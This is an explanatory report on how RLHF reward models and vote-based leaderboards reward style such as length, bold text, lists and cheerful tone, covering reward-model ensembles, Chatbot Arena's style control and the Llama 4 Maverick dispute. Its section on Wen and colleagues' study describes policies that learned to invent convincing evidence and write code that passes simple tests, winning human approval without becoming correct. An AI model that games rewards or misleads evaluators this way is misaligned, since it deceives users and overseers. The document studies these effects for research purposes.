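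The same effect appears in how DPO gets its pairs. If 0.37% of answers contain bold text and the five drafts for each prompt are independent, only 1.8% of prompts have a draft with bold text for the reward model to favour. Offline DPO stays at that share because it draws no new drafts during training. In iterative DPO, once 4.2% of answers contain bold text, 19% of prompts have at least one such draft, so the second round has about ten times as many chances to reward bold text.

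Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra formatting to the way online methods explore new answers, but weaker KL penalties may account for part of it. PPO started with a penalty of 0.01, against 0.1 for DPO. Iterative DPO replaced its reference model with the newest policy after each round, which also weakens the penalty. In the ideal case, each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(score/β), where β is the penalty, so three rounds multiply it by e^(3 × score/β), the same as one run with a third of the penalty. An offline run with a weaker penalty would have helped to separate the two explanations.

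The growth in formatting supports the separate-feature account, especially for bold text, which was almost absent at the start. It is harder to tell whether quality fell. The win rate tripled under iterative DPO, but GPT-4's judgments are also biased toward bold text, and the length correction does not remove that bias. On GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues' policies gained 2.5 points under offline DPO and 3.6 under iterative DPO but lost 3.3 under PPO. Their scores on MATH and HumanEval moved by less than two points. These tests would miss most changes in the quality of advice or explanation, so they neither confirm nor rule out that excessive style lowered quality.

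The public models also suggest that the injected bias was not unrealistically strong. RLHFlow's model used bold text in 41.5% of answers, well above the rate for any policy trained against the deliberately biased reward model. OpenRLHF's model used little bold text but more lists than any other model in the table. The two projects used different reward models and different training methods, so either could explain the contrast.

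### What averaging reward models leaves behind

If reward models made independent errors, averaging several would cancel much of the bias. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with reward models based on T5, an older family of Google language models. They pretrained five copies from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

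The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, but two reward models with different pretraining chose a different best draft out of 16 more than half the time. Training a policy against one reward model increased this disagreement, as the policy's answers moved away from the text on which the models had learned to agree.

The researchers combined five reward models at a time, usually by averaging their scores. On a Reddit summarization task judged by a larger T5 reward model, best-of-n answers chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's answers 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an average of five models with the same pretraining and 90% for five with different pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the reward the policy was trained on was still rising. This happened most often with a single reward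 model and least often with differently pretrained ones.

The larger model had learned from the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors it was supposed to detect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also judged the answers with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen that data. Its judgments again favoured the averaged reward models, but showed more cases in which further training made answers worse.

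Training against the average of five reward models did not stop the policy from adopting lists. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training, about half the policy's answers were lists. Unlike the data in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this data had no visible imbalance to explain the change, so counting lists before training would not have predicted it.

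Other habits also persisted. On the Reddit task, training against the average doubled the length of the summaries and of the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy in news summaries, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which makes false statements less likely but also makes the summaries less informative.

Eisenstein and colleagues say that all the reward models favoured these habits, but their own figures for lists are less uniform. Only three of the five reward models, when used alone, produced a policy that wrote lists in about half its answers. A preference can survive averaging even if some models don't share it. If three of five models give lists a bonus of b and the other two give none, the average bonus is still 0.6b. Averaging five independent random errors with equal variance, however, cuts their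 variance to a fifth. Averaging can therefore remove most of the random error and leave a common preference as a larger part of what remains.

The experiment partly supports both accounts of whether independently trained judges share a preference. Many errors were specific to one reward model, but other judges also preferred lists. These judges were less independent than judges from different companies would be, because they shared an architecture, text corpus and preference data. The study did not ask readers whether the lists helped, so part of the increase may have been an improvement.

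### Training that raised people's approval

Reward models can share a weakness because the people who supplied the votes had it too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could make people approve more answers without making more of them correct. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training a policy on human preferences.

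In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B read passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). For each question about a passage, it had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The reward model had learned from earlier human judgments of such arguments in one version, and from general votes on Chatbot Arena in another. In the second task, a model based on DeepSeek Coder 7B wrote programs. A pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests, so the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests.

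The researchers trained all three policies with PPO. They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Neither group knew whether an answer came from a policy before or after training, and both earned more for correct judgments.

| Reward during training | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
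|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. People became worse at judging the answers even though they spent at least as long on them, and in the first row they did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise is not due to a change in which questions it got wrong.

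After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic, but they more often passed the tests the students wrote. The study is about what wins approval in general, and only partly about style, because invented evidence is false content and the programs became less polished.

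#### The dispute over the reading task

The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* examined the code and found that the reading task cut passages too short. In about 86–88% of examples, the policy did not have enough information to find the answer, so it could do little except guess and argue persuasively. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they had no way to favour a correct answer over a plausible one.

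When they reran the version based on Arena votes with its original settings, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. They then switched to Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. When they kept the new model but withheld the passage, as in the original study, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. The missing passage therefore explains why the policy did not learn to answer correctly, but the change of model or the added reasoning must explain why accuracy no longer fell.

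Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since a hurried human reviewer cannot check a long passage either. However, their paper did not mention the limited information and presented the training as standard practice. A reward model with no access to the source is an extreme case of a judge under time pressure, because it cannot even look up a quotation, as a hurried person could.

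The rerun did not include the human study, the other reading reward or the programming task. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, a milder version of the same problem. The original measurements still show that people approved more wrong answers from these particular policies. When Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on correctness, wrong answers gained much less approval than with the imperfect rewards.

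The reading results are weak evidence for the prediction that quality can eventually fall. A reward model without the passage has almost no way to measure the quality term in the formula proxy = quality + b × style, so whatever makes an argument sound good dominates the score. When the reward model had the passage, the policy could earn a higher score more easily by answering correctly.

### Verbal habits traced to a reward

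Companies have described habits that their widely used chatbots developed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Users left one on only about 0.1% of messages. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance that a message would receive a heart, rather than to compare pairs of answers.

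The policy, a version of Llama 3 70B, learned by repeated best-of-n. It wrote four drafts, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. Meta trained three versions with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the reward for hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and 0.3 raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell at both weights, and fell more at 0.3.

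The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. When training put too much emphasis on hearts, the model also began to repeat closing phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users in the data often left a heart as they ended a conversation on a friendly note. This is an example of causal Goodhart, since friendly goodbyes tend to accompany satisfying conversations but don't make them satisfying.

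One version had no reward for hearts, so the experiment has a baseline for testing whether a feature grows with the reward. The friendlier tone and extra goodbyes are evidence that it does. But users did leave more hearts, so some may have liked the new tone. The published comparison does not separate the effect of the tone from that of the goodbyes.

#### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in playful metaphors. The habit grew with later models and was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. By these figures, a Nerdy response was nearly 80 times as likely as any other to mention one.

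OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. That percentage measures how widespread the preference was, but not its size. The answers also differed in other ways, so the reward may have favoured a playful manner that often came with those words. Replacing the word and scoring the answer again would have shown whether the word itself raised the score.

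The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be Nerdy, yet mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion in training samples without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. It also describes how such a habit can reinforce itself. Training makes the word more common, the model's answers become examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model learns the word by imitation. Wang and colleagues describe a related loop in which policies and their judges adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

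Few people would say that mentioning goblins improves an answer, so the increase in these mentions is unusually good evidence that an identifiable feature can grow for reasons unrelated to quality. The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the increase is weaker, because OpenAI does not report training a second model without it. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

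## The 2024 style control on Chatbot Arena

A model that has learned to please a judge with bold text and lists can also rise on a leaderboard based on votes. By August 2024, users of Chatbot Arena were asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS, the research group that ran the Arena, suspected that the length and formatting of the answers were affecting the rankings. Its *Does style matter?* presents a second ranking that estimates how the models would compare if they all wrote in the same style.

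### From votes to ranks

The Arena hides the models' names until a user has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed do not count toward the ranking.

The Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game, by more when the result is more surprising. Recent games therefore count for more. This suits chess players, whose skill changes, but most language models stay the same after release. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the group switched for this reason to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes together and ignores their order. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

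The leaderboard scales Bradley-Terry scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. In December 2023, the March version of GPT-4 had 1201 points and the June version had 1152. This 49-point gap gives the March version a 57% chance of winning a vote between the two.

LMSYS estimated the uncertainty in each score by repeatedly resampling the recorded votes and recomputing the scores. The spread of the results gives each model a confidence interval. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Models with overlapping intervals can therefore share a place, and five shared sixth place in August 2024. When scores are this close, a change of a few points can move a model several ranks.

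### Adding style to the regression

LMSYS fits the scores by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 in the column for the model on the left, −1 in the column for the model on the right, and 0 in the columns for all the other models. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. Each model's score is its fitted coefficient.

Style control adds four more columns, for the length of the answer in tokens and for the numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items. The regression then becomes

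log-odds that A beats B = (r_A − r_B) + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and r_A and r_B are the models' scores. Each z measures how far the two answers differ in one style feature, and each c is the weight voters appear to give that difference. The formula has the same form as the earlier one, proxy = quality + b × style, with c in place of b. If voters' only mistakes were careless clicks, every win rate would move closer to 50%, but the style coefficients would be close to zero.

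To calculate z, LMSYS starts with a relative difference:

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the difference in length divided by the total length is 20/1020, or about 0.02, ignoring the sign. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but a reader would hardly notice the first, while in the second pair one answer is twice as long as the other.

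The formula works less well for features that many answers lack. If one answer has no bold text, the value is 1 whether the other has one bold phrase or twenty, so the measure depends heavily on which answer uses bold at all. If neither answer has any bold text, the formula divides by zero. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reused the method to compare chat models that AI agents had trained, and set the value to zero when neither answer had the feature.

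The last step is to standardize these differences, so that one unit equals one standard deviation across all the votes. This puts the four coefficients on the same scale.

### What the coefficients mean

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with only the three formatting features, and with only length. Each percentage is how often an answer would beat one from a model with the same score if it were one standard deviation higher on that feature and equal on the others.

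| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 (56.2%) | | 0.267 (56.6%) |
| Lists | 0.031 (50.8%) | 0.111 (52.8%) | |
| Headers | 0.024 (50.6%) | 0.044 (51.1%) | |
| Bold text | 0.019 (50.5%) | 0.056 (51.4%) | |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the length coefficient of 0.249 gives a win probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.249), or 56.2%, for a response one standard deviation longer, other things being equal. That extra length adds 43 leaderboard points, nearly the gap between the two versions of GPT-4, while a one-standard-deviation increase in lists adds 5. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that formatting was secondary.

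The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression omits length. Longer answers tend to contain more list items, so without a length term the list coefficient includes part of the effect of length. In an ordinary linear regression, the increase would equal the length coefficient multiplied by the extra length that goes with one more unit of lists, and this is roughly true here too. The list coefficient increases by 0.080 and the length coefficient is 0.249, so length would account for the increase if answers one standard deviation higher on lists were about a third of a standard deviation longer (0.080/0.249 = 0.32).

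When the formatting variables are left out of the regression, the length coefficient rises only from 0.249 to 0.267. Length and lists are correlated, but the formatting coefficients are so small that omitting them has little effect on the length coefficient.

#### Whether length always dominates

The order is different in the votes that Huang and colleagues collected in two rounds in October 2026 from visitors to a language-modelling conference and people online. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

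| Feature | Arena, 2024 | *RSI Arena*, first round | *RSI Arena*, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

In both rounds, the coefficient for lists was clearly larger than on the Arena. The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.223 to about zero between rounds, although the voting interface stayed the same. Each round had at most about a thousand usable votes, too few to separate features that usually appear together. The Arena has far more votes, and its estimates seem steadier. For example, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports coefficients of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headers in a later fit that also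 included tone and emojis.

In the French arena that *What Wins a Vote?* analyses, bold text mattered more than length. In a regression that included length and several measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, one standard deviation of bold text raised the odds of winning by 11.0%, compared with 8.3% for length and a statistically insignificant 1.7% for lists. The study standardized the raw difference between two answers, while Chatbot Arena uses the relative difference, so their figures are not directly comparable. Chatbot Arena's finding that length matters most is specific to its voters, its models and its way of measuring style, so another arena that wants to control for style has to estimate its own coefficients.

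### How the ranking changed

The table shows ranks on the overall leaderboard for some of the models that LMSYS lists.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, April preview | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
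| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November preview | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

Grok-2-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were tied for sixth place without style control and 14 places apart with it. The top ranks changed little, and the latest version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first under every control. Llama 3.1 405B had the same overall rank with all four controls as with none, although LMSYS describes it as rising substantially.

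On a subset of harder prompts, Llama did rise, from fourth to third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to seventh. GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th and Grok-2-mini from fifth to 13th. The adjustment moved these models about as far as it did on the full set, although one might expect users to judge hard prompts more on content.

#### Why formatting control moved Claude 3 Opus further

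Length has by far the largest coefficient, yet controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus by two places, while controlling for formatting alone raised it by eight. With both, it rose by six. The coefficients suggest an explanation. Suppose a model's answers are half a standard deviation shorter than its rivals' and 1.5 standard deviations lower on each of the three formatting features. Each control raises the model's score by the coefficient multiplied by the shortfall:

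length only: 0.267 × 0.5 = 0.13, or 23 points

formatting only: (0.111 + 0.044 + 0.056) × 1.5 = 0.32, or 55 points

all four: 0.249 × 0.5 + (0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019) × 1.5 = 0.24, or 41 points

These adjustments have the same order as Opus's ranks. When the regression omits length, the formatting coefficients also capture the effect of length, so a plainly formatted model's score is adjusted as if its answers were as short as they are plain. When the regression includes length, the adjustment for length reflects the answers' actual length. The formatting-only column therefore overstates how much plain formatting hurt Opus.

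The same arithmetic fits Grok-2-mini, which fell furthest with all four controls. A model one standard deviation above its rivals on every feature would lose 46 points under length control, 37 under formatting control and 56 under both. These profiles are guesses, because LMSYS does not give each model's average length or amount of formatting, and a model's rank also depends on how the scores of nearby models change.

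Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows a similar pattern on a leaderboard based on votes in the company's own chat application. The rankings can be adjusted for length, Markdown and loading time. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth with the Markdown control alone but stayed ninth with all three controls. Scale AI had noticed that o3 often returned its answers without Markdown, so the plain formatting partly reflected how the company had set up the model.

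### Where the style estimates come from

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their votes, and A's answers are on average one standard deviation longer. These two facts don't show whether length helped A, because a higher score for A would explain the 60% equally well. The regression estimates the effect of length from the variation around that average. Length gets a positive coefficient if A wins more often than usual when its answer is unusually long compared with B's, and less often when it is unusually short.

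The regression then applies that coefficient to the average difference between the models. A 60% win rate is a log-odds of 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for A's extra length leaves 0.156, which is a win rate of 54%. This second step assumes that a model's habit of writing long answers affects voters the same way as one unusually long answer from that model.

The assumption can easily fail. Refusals, for example, are usually short and unformatted, and they usually lose. If they accounted for half of the length coefficient, style control would overrate a concise model that never refuses by about 22 points for each standard deviation by which its answers are shorter. LMSYS notes that explaining reasoning step by step may make an answer both longer and more accurate, and says its observational analysis cannot account for such links between length and quality. It hoped to run randomized trials of length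 and Markdown, which would settle the question more directly.

The adjustment can also be too small. If a model puts the same amount of bold text in every answer, it provides almost no variation for estimating the effect of bold, so any effect on voters stays in the model's score. In the French data, one standard deviation of bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning when the regression ignored which models wrote the answers, but only 11.0% when each model had its own coefficient. Much of the drop is probably because models that people like for other reasons also use more bold. Some of it could be a real effect of bold text that was included in the models' coefficients.

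#### One coefficient for every vote

Style control uses a single average coefficient for each feature, but the effect of style varies with the length of the answer, the length of the conversation and the task. In the French arena, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. The same increase in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds when people voted after one exchange and 7.4% when they voted after several. Bold text had a clear positive association with votes on requests for advice and summaries, but not on translations. An average coefficient will overcorrect a model whose votes come mostly from long conversations and undercorrect one that people mostly ask for advice.

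A single score per model is only an approximation. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The effect was larger for models whose answers were more alike in wording and formatting. Voters comparing two very similar answers may give more weight to the few details that differ, which could include formatting. Correcting for the effect improved predictions of individual votes but barely changed the leaderboard order.

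#### A model that changed its style

One case in *RSI Arena* comes close to a direct test of how much style control removes. The answers of a model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a median length of 61 tokens in the first round and 508 after three more days of training on users' votes. NVIDIA's own version of the same base model took part in both rounds unchanged, so its rating can serve as a reference.

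| Gap to NVIDIA's model | First round | Second round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without style control | −386 | −81 | 305 points |
| With style control | −207 | −35 | 172 points |

Style control removed less than half of the gain. Much of the remaining 172 points could be real, because a 61-token answer must often leave out something the user needs, and the extra training may have improved the model in other ways. The control would have removed the whole gain if it worked perfectly and longer answers were no better. The first-round ratings are also uncertain by 60 points or more in either direction. Among all ten agent-trained models in that round, the correlation between median answer length and rating fell only from 0.78 to 0.72 when Huang and colleagues applied the control. People may have had good reasons to prefer the models that gave longer answers, or the control may have been too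 weak, and the ratings aren't enough to tell which.

### If formatting helps readers

If bold text helps people find what they need, style control underrates a model that uses it well. It removes the entire bonus that voters give bold text, including any part that readers would endorse on reflection. The adjusted score therefore reflects quality only if readers would endorse none of that bonus.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which describes the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, says more carefully that style control estimates what people would prefer if every model had the same style. That estimate is useful to a developer who plans to reformat a model's output. The unadjusted ranking may be more useful to a person choosing a chatbot, who will read the answers as the model formats them.

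*What Wins a Vote?* checked whether controlling for style brings a ranking closer to tests of ability. For 38 models, the unadjusted French ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure that combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after also controlling for length and language. Formatting control gave a slightly lower correlation on all seven measures of ability in the study. None of these differences was statistically significant, and some of the comparisons covered only ten models, so the control may have done no harm. There is no sign that it helped, though, which is a poor result for a method meant to separate substance from style. (Tests of ability also leave out much of what people want from an answer, such as clear explanation.)

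The size of the adjustment does not show whether formatting misled voters or helped them. In the same study, the change in a model's rating correlated at −0.98 with how heavily the model formatted its answers. A control with positive coefficients will lower the ratings of heavy formatters in either case.

### What the four features leave out

The effect of any style feature left out of the regression can remain in the models' scores. The 2024 version did not measure emojis, tone, confident wording or vocabulary. In the French data, an increase of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a larger difference than for bold text or length. Variety was almost unrelated to length, so controlling for length would not have removed its effect. It isn't clear that this effect should be removed, since a varied vocabulary may reflect more specific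 content.

Leaving a feature out of the regression can also distort the coefficients of the features that remain, as leaving out length did for lists. Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, even with length and Markdown in the regression. It suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, or that loading time stands in for something the regression does not measure. The coefficients for lists and headers could also include the effects of unmeasured features, which would be harder to notice because a preference for lists is more plausible than a preference for waiting.

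The regression can easily take new features, and Arena has since added more. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, one added in May 2026 corrects for a bias toward the answer on the left in one type of vote. Each new term corrects only for something its designers have already thought of and found a way to count.

### AlpacaEval's length adjustment

LMSYS took the idea of style control from AlpacaEval's correction for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a regression that estimates how often a model would beat the reference answers if both were the same length. It measures the difference in length as

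tanh((length_A − length_B) / standard deviation of the difference)

Tanh flattens out for large values. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give 0.995, so when the length gap is already large, widening it barely changes the correction. The formula also uses the absolute gap in length, so 500 against 520 tokens counts the same as 20 against 40. The Arena uses the relative difference, which is much larger for the second pair.

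*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* calls length an undesirable mediator, a step on the path from the model to the verdict. LMSYS calls its style features confounders, outside influences on both the model's apparent strength and the vote. "Mediator" is the better term in both cases because the model produces the length and formatting of its answers. The term also makes it easier to see that the adjustment involves a judgment. Statistics can estimate how much of a model's advantage passes through its formatting, but whether that part is undesirable depends on what the ranking is for.

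The main evidence for AlpacaEval's length adjustment is that it brought the benchmark's results closer to Chatbot Arena's and made them harder to inflate by asking a model for longer answers. But in early 2024 the Arena had no style control, and its voters also favoured length. The closer match suggests that GPT-4 gave length more weight than the voters did, and that the adjustment removed some of the excess. The match cannot show that the adjustment also removed whatever preference for length the two shared.

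## Leaderboards after style control: emojis, Llama 4 and current practice

The 2024 style control did not adjust for emojis or tone. By spring 2025, newer models on the Arena had become more expressive, and LMArena, the company that grew out of LMSYS's project, wanted to know whether this was winning the models votes. On 22 April 2025, it published an extended regression called sentiment control.

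### Emojis and tone

LMArena kept length, headers, bold text and lists in the regression and added the number of emojis and a label for tone. It had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, read each conversation and sort the chatbot's tone into one of five classes. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. LMArena instructed Gemini to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so a warm answer about a funeral could still count as positive.

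LMArena fitted the regression twice, the second time without length and formatting.

| Feature | All features | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | |
| Headers | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
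| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Voters leaned toward cheerful answers and away from neutral or mildly negative ones. Once the regression accounted for tone, emojis made almost no difference. If LMArena standardized the features as LMSYS had, an answer with one standard deviation more emojis lost less than one leaderboard point. The French arena's regression included only formatting, so some of the small positive association it found for emojis may come from the cheerful writing that often accompanies them.

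The tone coefficients show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. Moving from neutral to very positive changes two columns of the regression at once, and after standardization the size of each step depends on how common the label is. The raw win rates suggest a much larger effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to about 98 leaderboard points, but those answers may also have been longer or come from better models.

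LMArena notes that positive tone has a strong effect "even without formatting", but leaving length and formatting out of the regression probably inflates that effect, as leaving out length did for lists in 2024. In the full regression, the coefficient for very positive tone is about a third smaller but still positive.

Oddly, very negative answers beat neutral answers 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena suggests that many of them answered requests such as "Roast me", where the user wanted to be insulted. A coefficient near zero could therefore result from a large bonus on such requests and a large penalty everywhere else.

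With all the controls applied, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, so these changes are weak evidence about the effect of tone alone. LMArena warns that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may be correlated with better answers.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The experimental Maverick had already caused a dispute two weeks earlier. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025, but it had entered a separate "experimental chat version" in the Arena, which took second place. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), testers soon reported that Maverick performed quite differently on other platforms, even with Meta's recommended system prompt (standing instructions to the model). With style control on, the experimental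 version dropped to fifth.

On 8 April LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It said it was updating its policies and would add the public version to the Arena. The Decoder found that the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers in the released battles, with frequent emoticons. By 12 April the public version was in 32nd place on the leaderboard.

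Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to services that had not yet set the model up properly. He denied that Meta had trained on test questions. Faulty hosting may explain some complaints about the public model, but LMArena's statement makes clear that the Arena had ranked a different one.

This is a fairly pure case of adversarial Goodhart. Meta wanted a high rank and customized a model for the people whose votes decided it. Style control corrected for some of this, but the model lost three places and stayed in the top five, so it kept most of its advantage. The four features in the control did not include emoticons or a chatty manner, and a single average coefficient for length may have been too small for answers written to please these voters.

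The 30-place gap between the two versions may not be due to style alone, because they were different models and may also have differed in how well they understood questions or followed instructions. The Decoder points out that many scores on the leaderboard were close together, and that older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On an index of seven standard tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, the public Maverick scored 49, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one point behind GPT-4o. Its 32nd place may therefore reflect voters' tastes as much as the experimental version's second place did. To isolate style, researchers would have to rewrite the experimental version's answers in the public version's manner and collect new votes on the pairs.

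### Private testing and access to votes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. Companies could enter models under code names, look at the scores and publish only the one they liked best. The study draws on 2 million battles and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of its authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared in few battles.

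Choosing among variants is best-of-n applied to models instead of drafts, and part of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each collects 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Each score then has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 27 scores is on average about two standard errors above the mean, so the winner looks roughly 13 points better than it is. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar figure of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that the boost shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. It rejects a claim that private testing can add 100 points or more, because that number came from a simulation whose spread the critics chose themselves.

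LMArena has the stronger argument about luck. But variants can also differ in style, and if one writes the long, cheerful, bulleted answers that voters favour, new voters with the same tastes will keep confirming its lead, however many of them there are. LMArena's claim that any sizeable boost has to come from substantial improvement in the model is true only if whatever wins votes is an improvement, which is the point in dispute.

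The two sides also disagree about how the Arena's data is distributed. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the test prompts and OpenAI 20.4%. LMArena objects that the study puts open models at 8.8% when the official figure is 40.9%. Most of that gap comes from what counts as open, since the study gives fully open-source models 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

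Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. As LMArena points out in its reply, Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain with human voters. It also can't separate style from substance, because a model trained on Arena data may learn which layouts win but also gets practice on the kinds of questions Arena users ask.

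### The Arena's rules in 2026

Readers still had to switch on style control in April 2025, but it later became the default. On 26 August 2025, Arena announced in its changelog that the leaderboard for search-assisted answers would default to the plain Bradley-Terry model, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This implies that style control had become the default elsewhere. The changelog has recorded changes of method since July 2025 but has no entry for the switch to style control by default, so that probably happened between April and July of that year. Arena still publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

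The default control probably still covers only the four features from 2024. LMArena had planned to extend sentiment control to every category, but the 140,000 conversations it released in July include only "markdown and token counts for style control" (LMArena, 2025). LMArena also reports in that release that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable over time, so voters do not seem to have learned to discount long or formatted answers.

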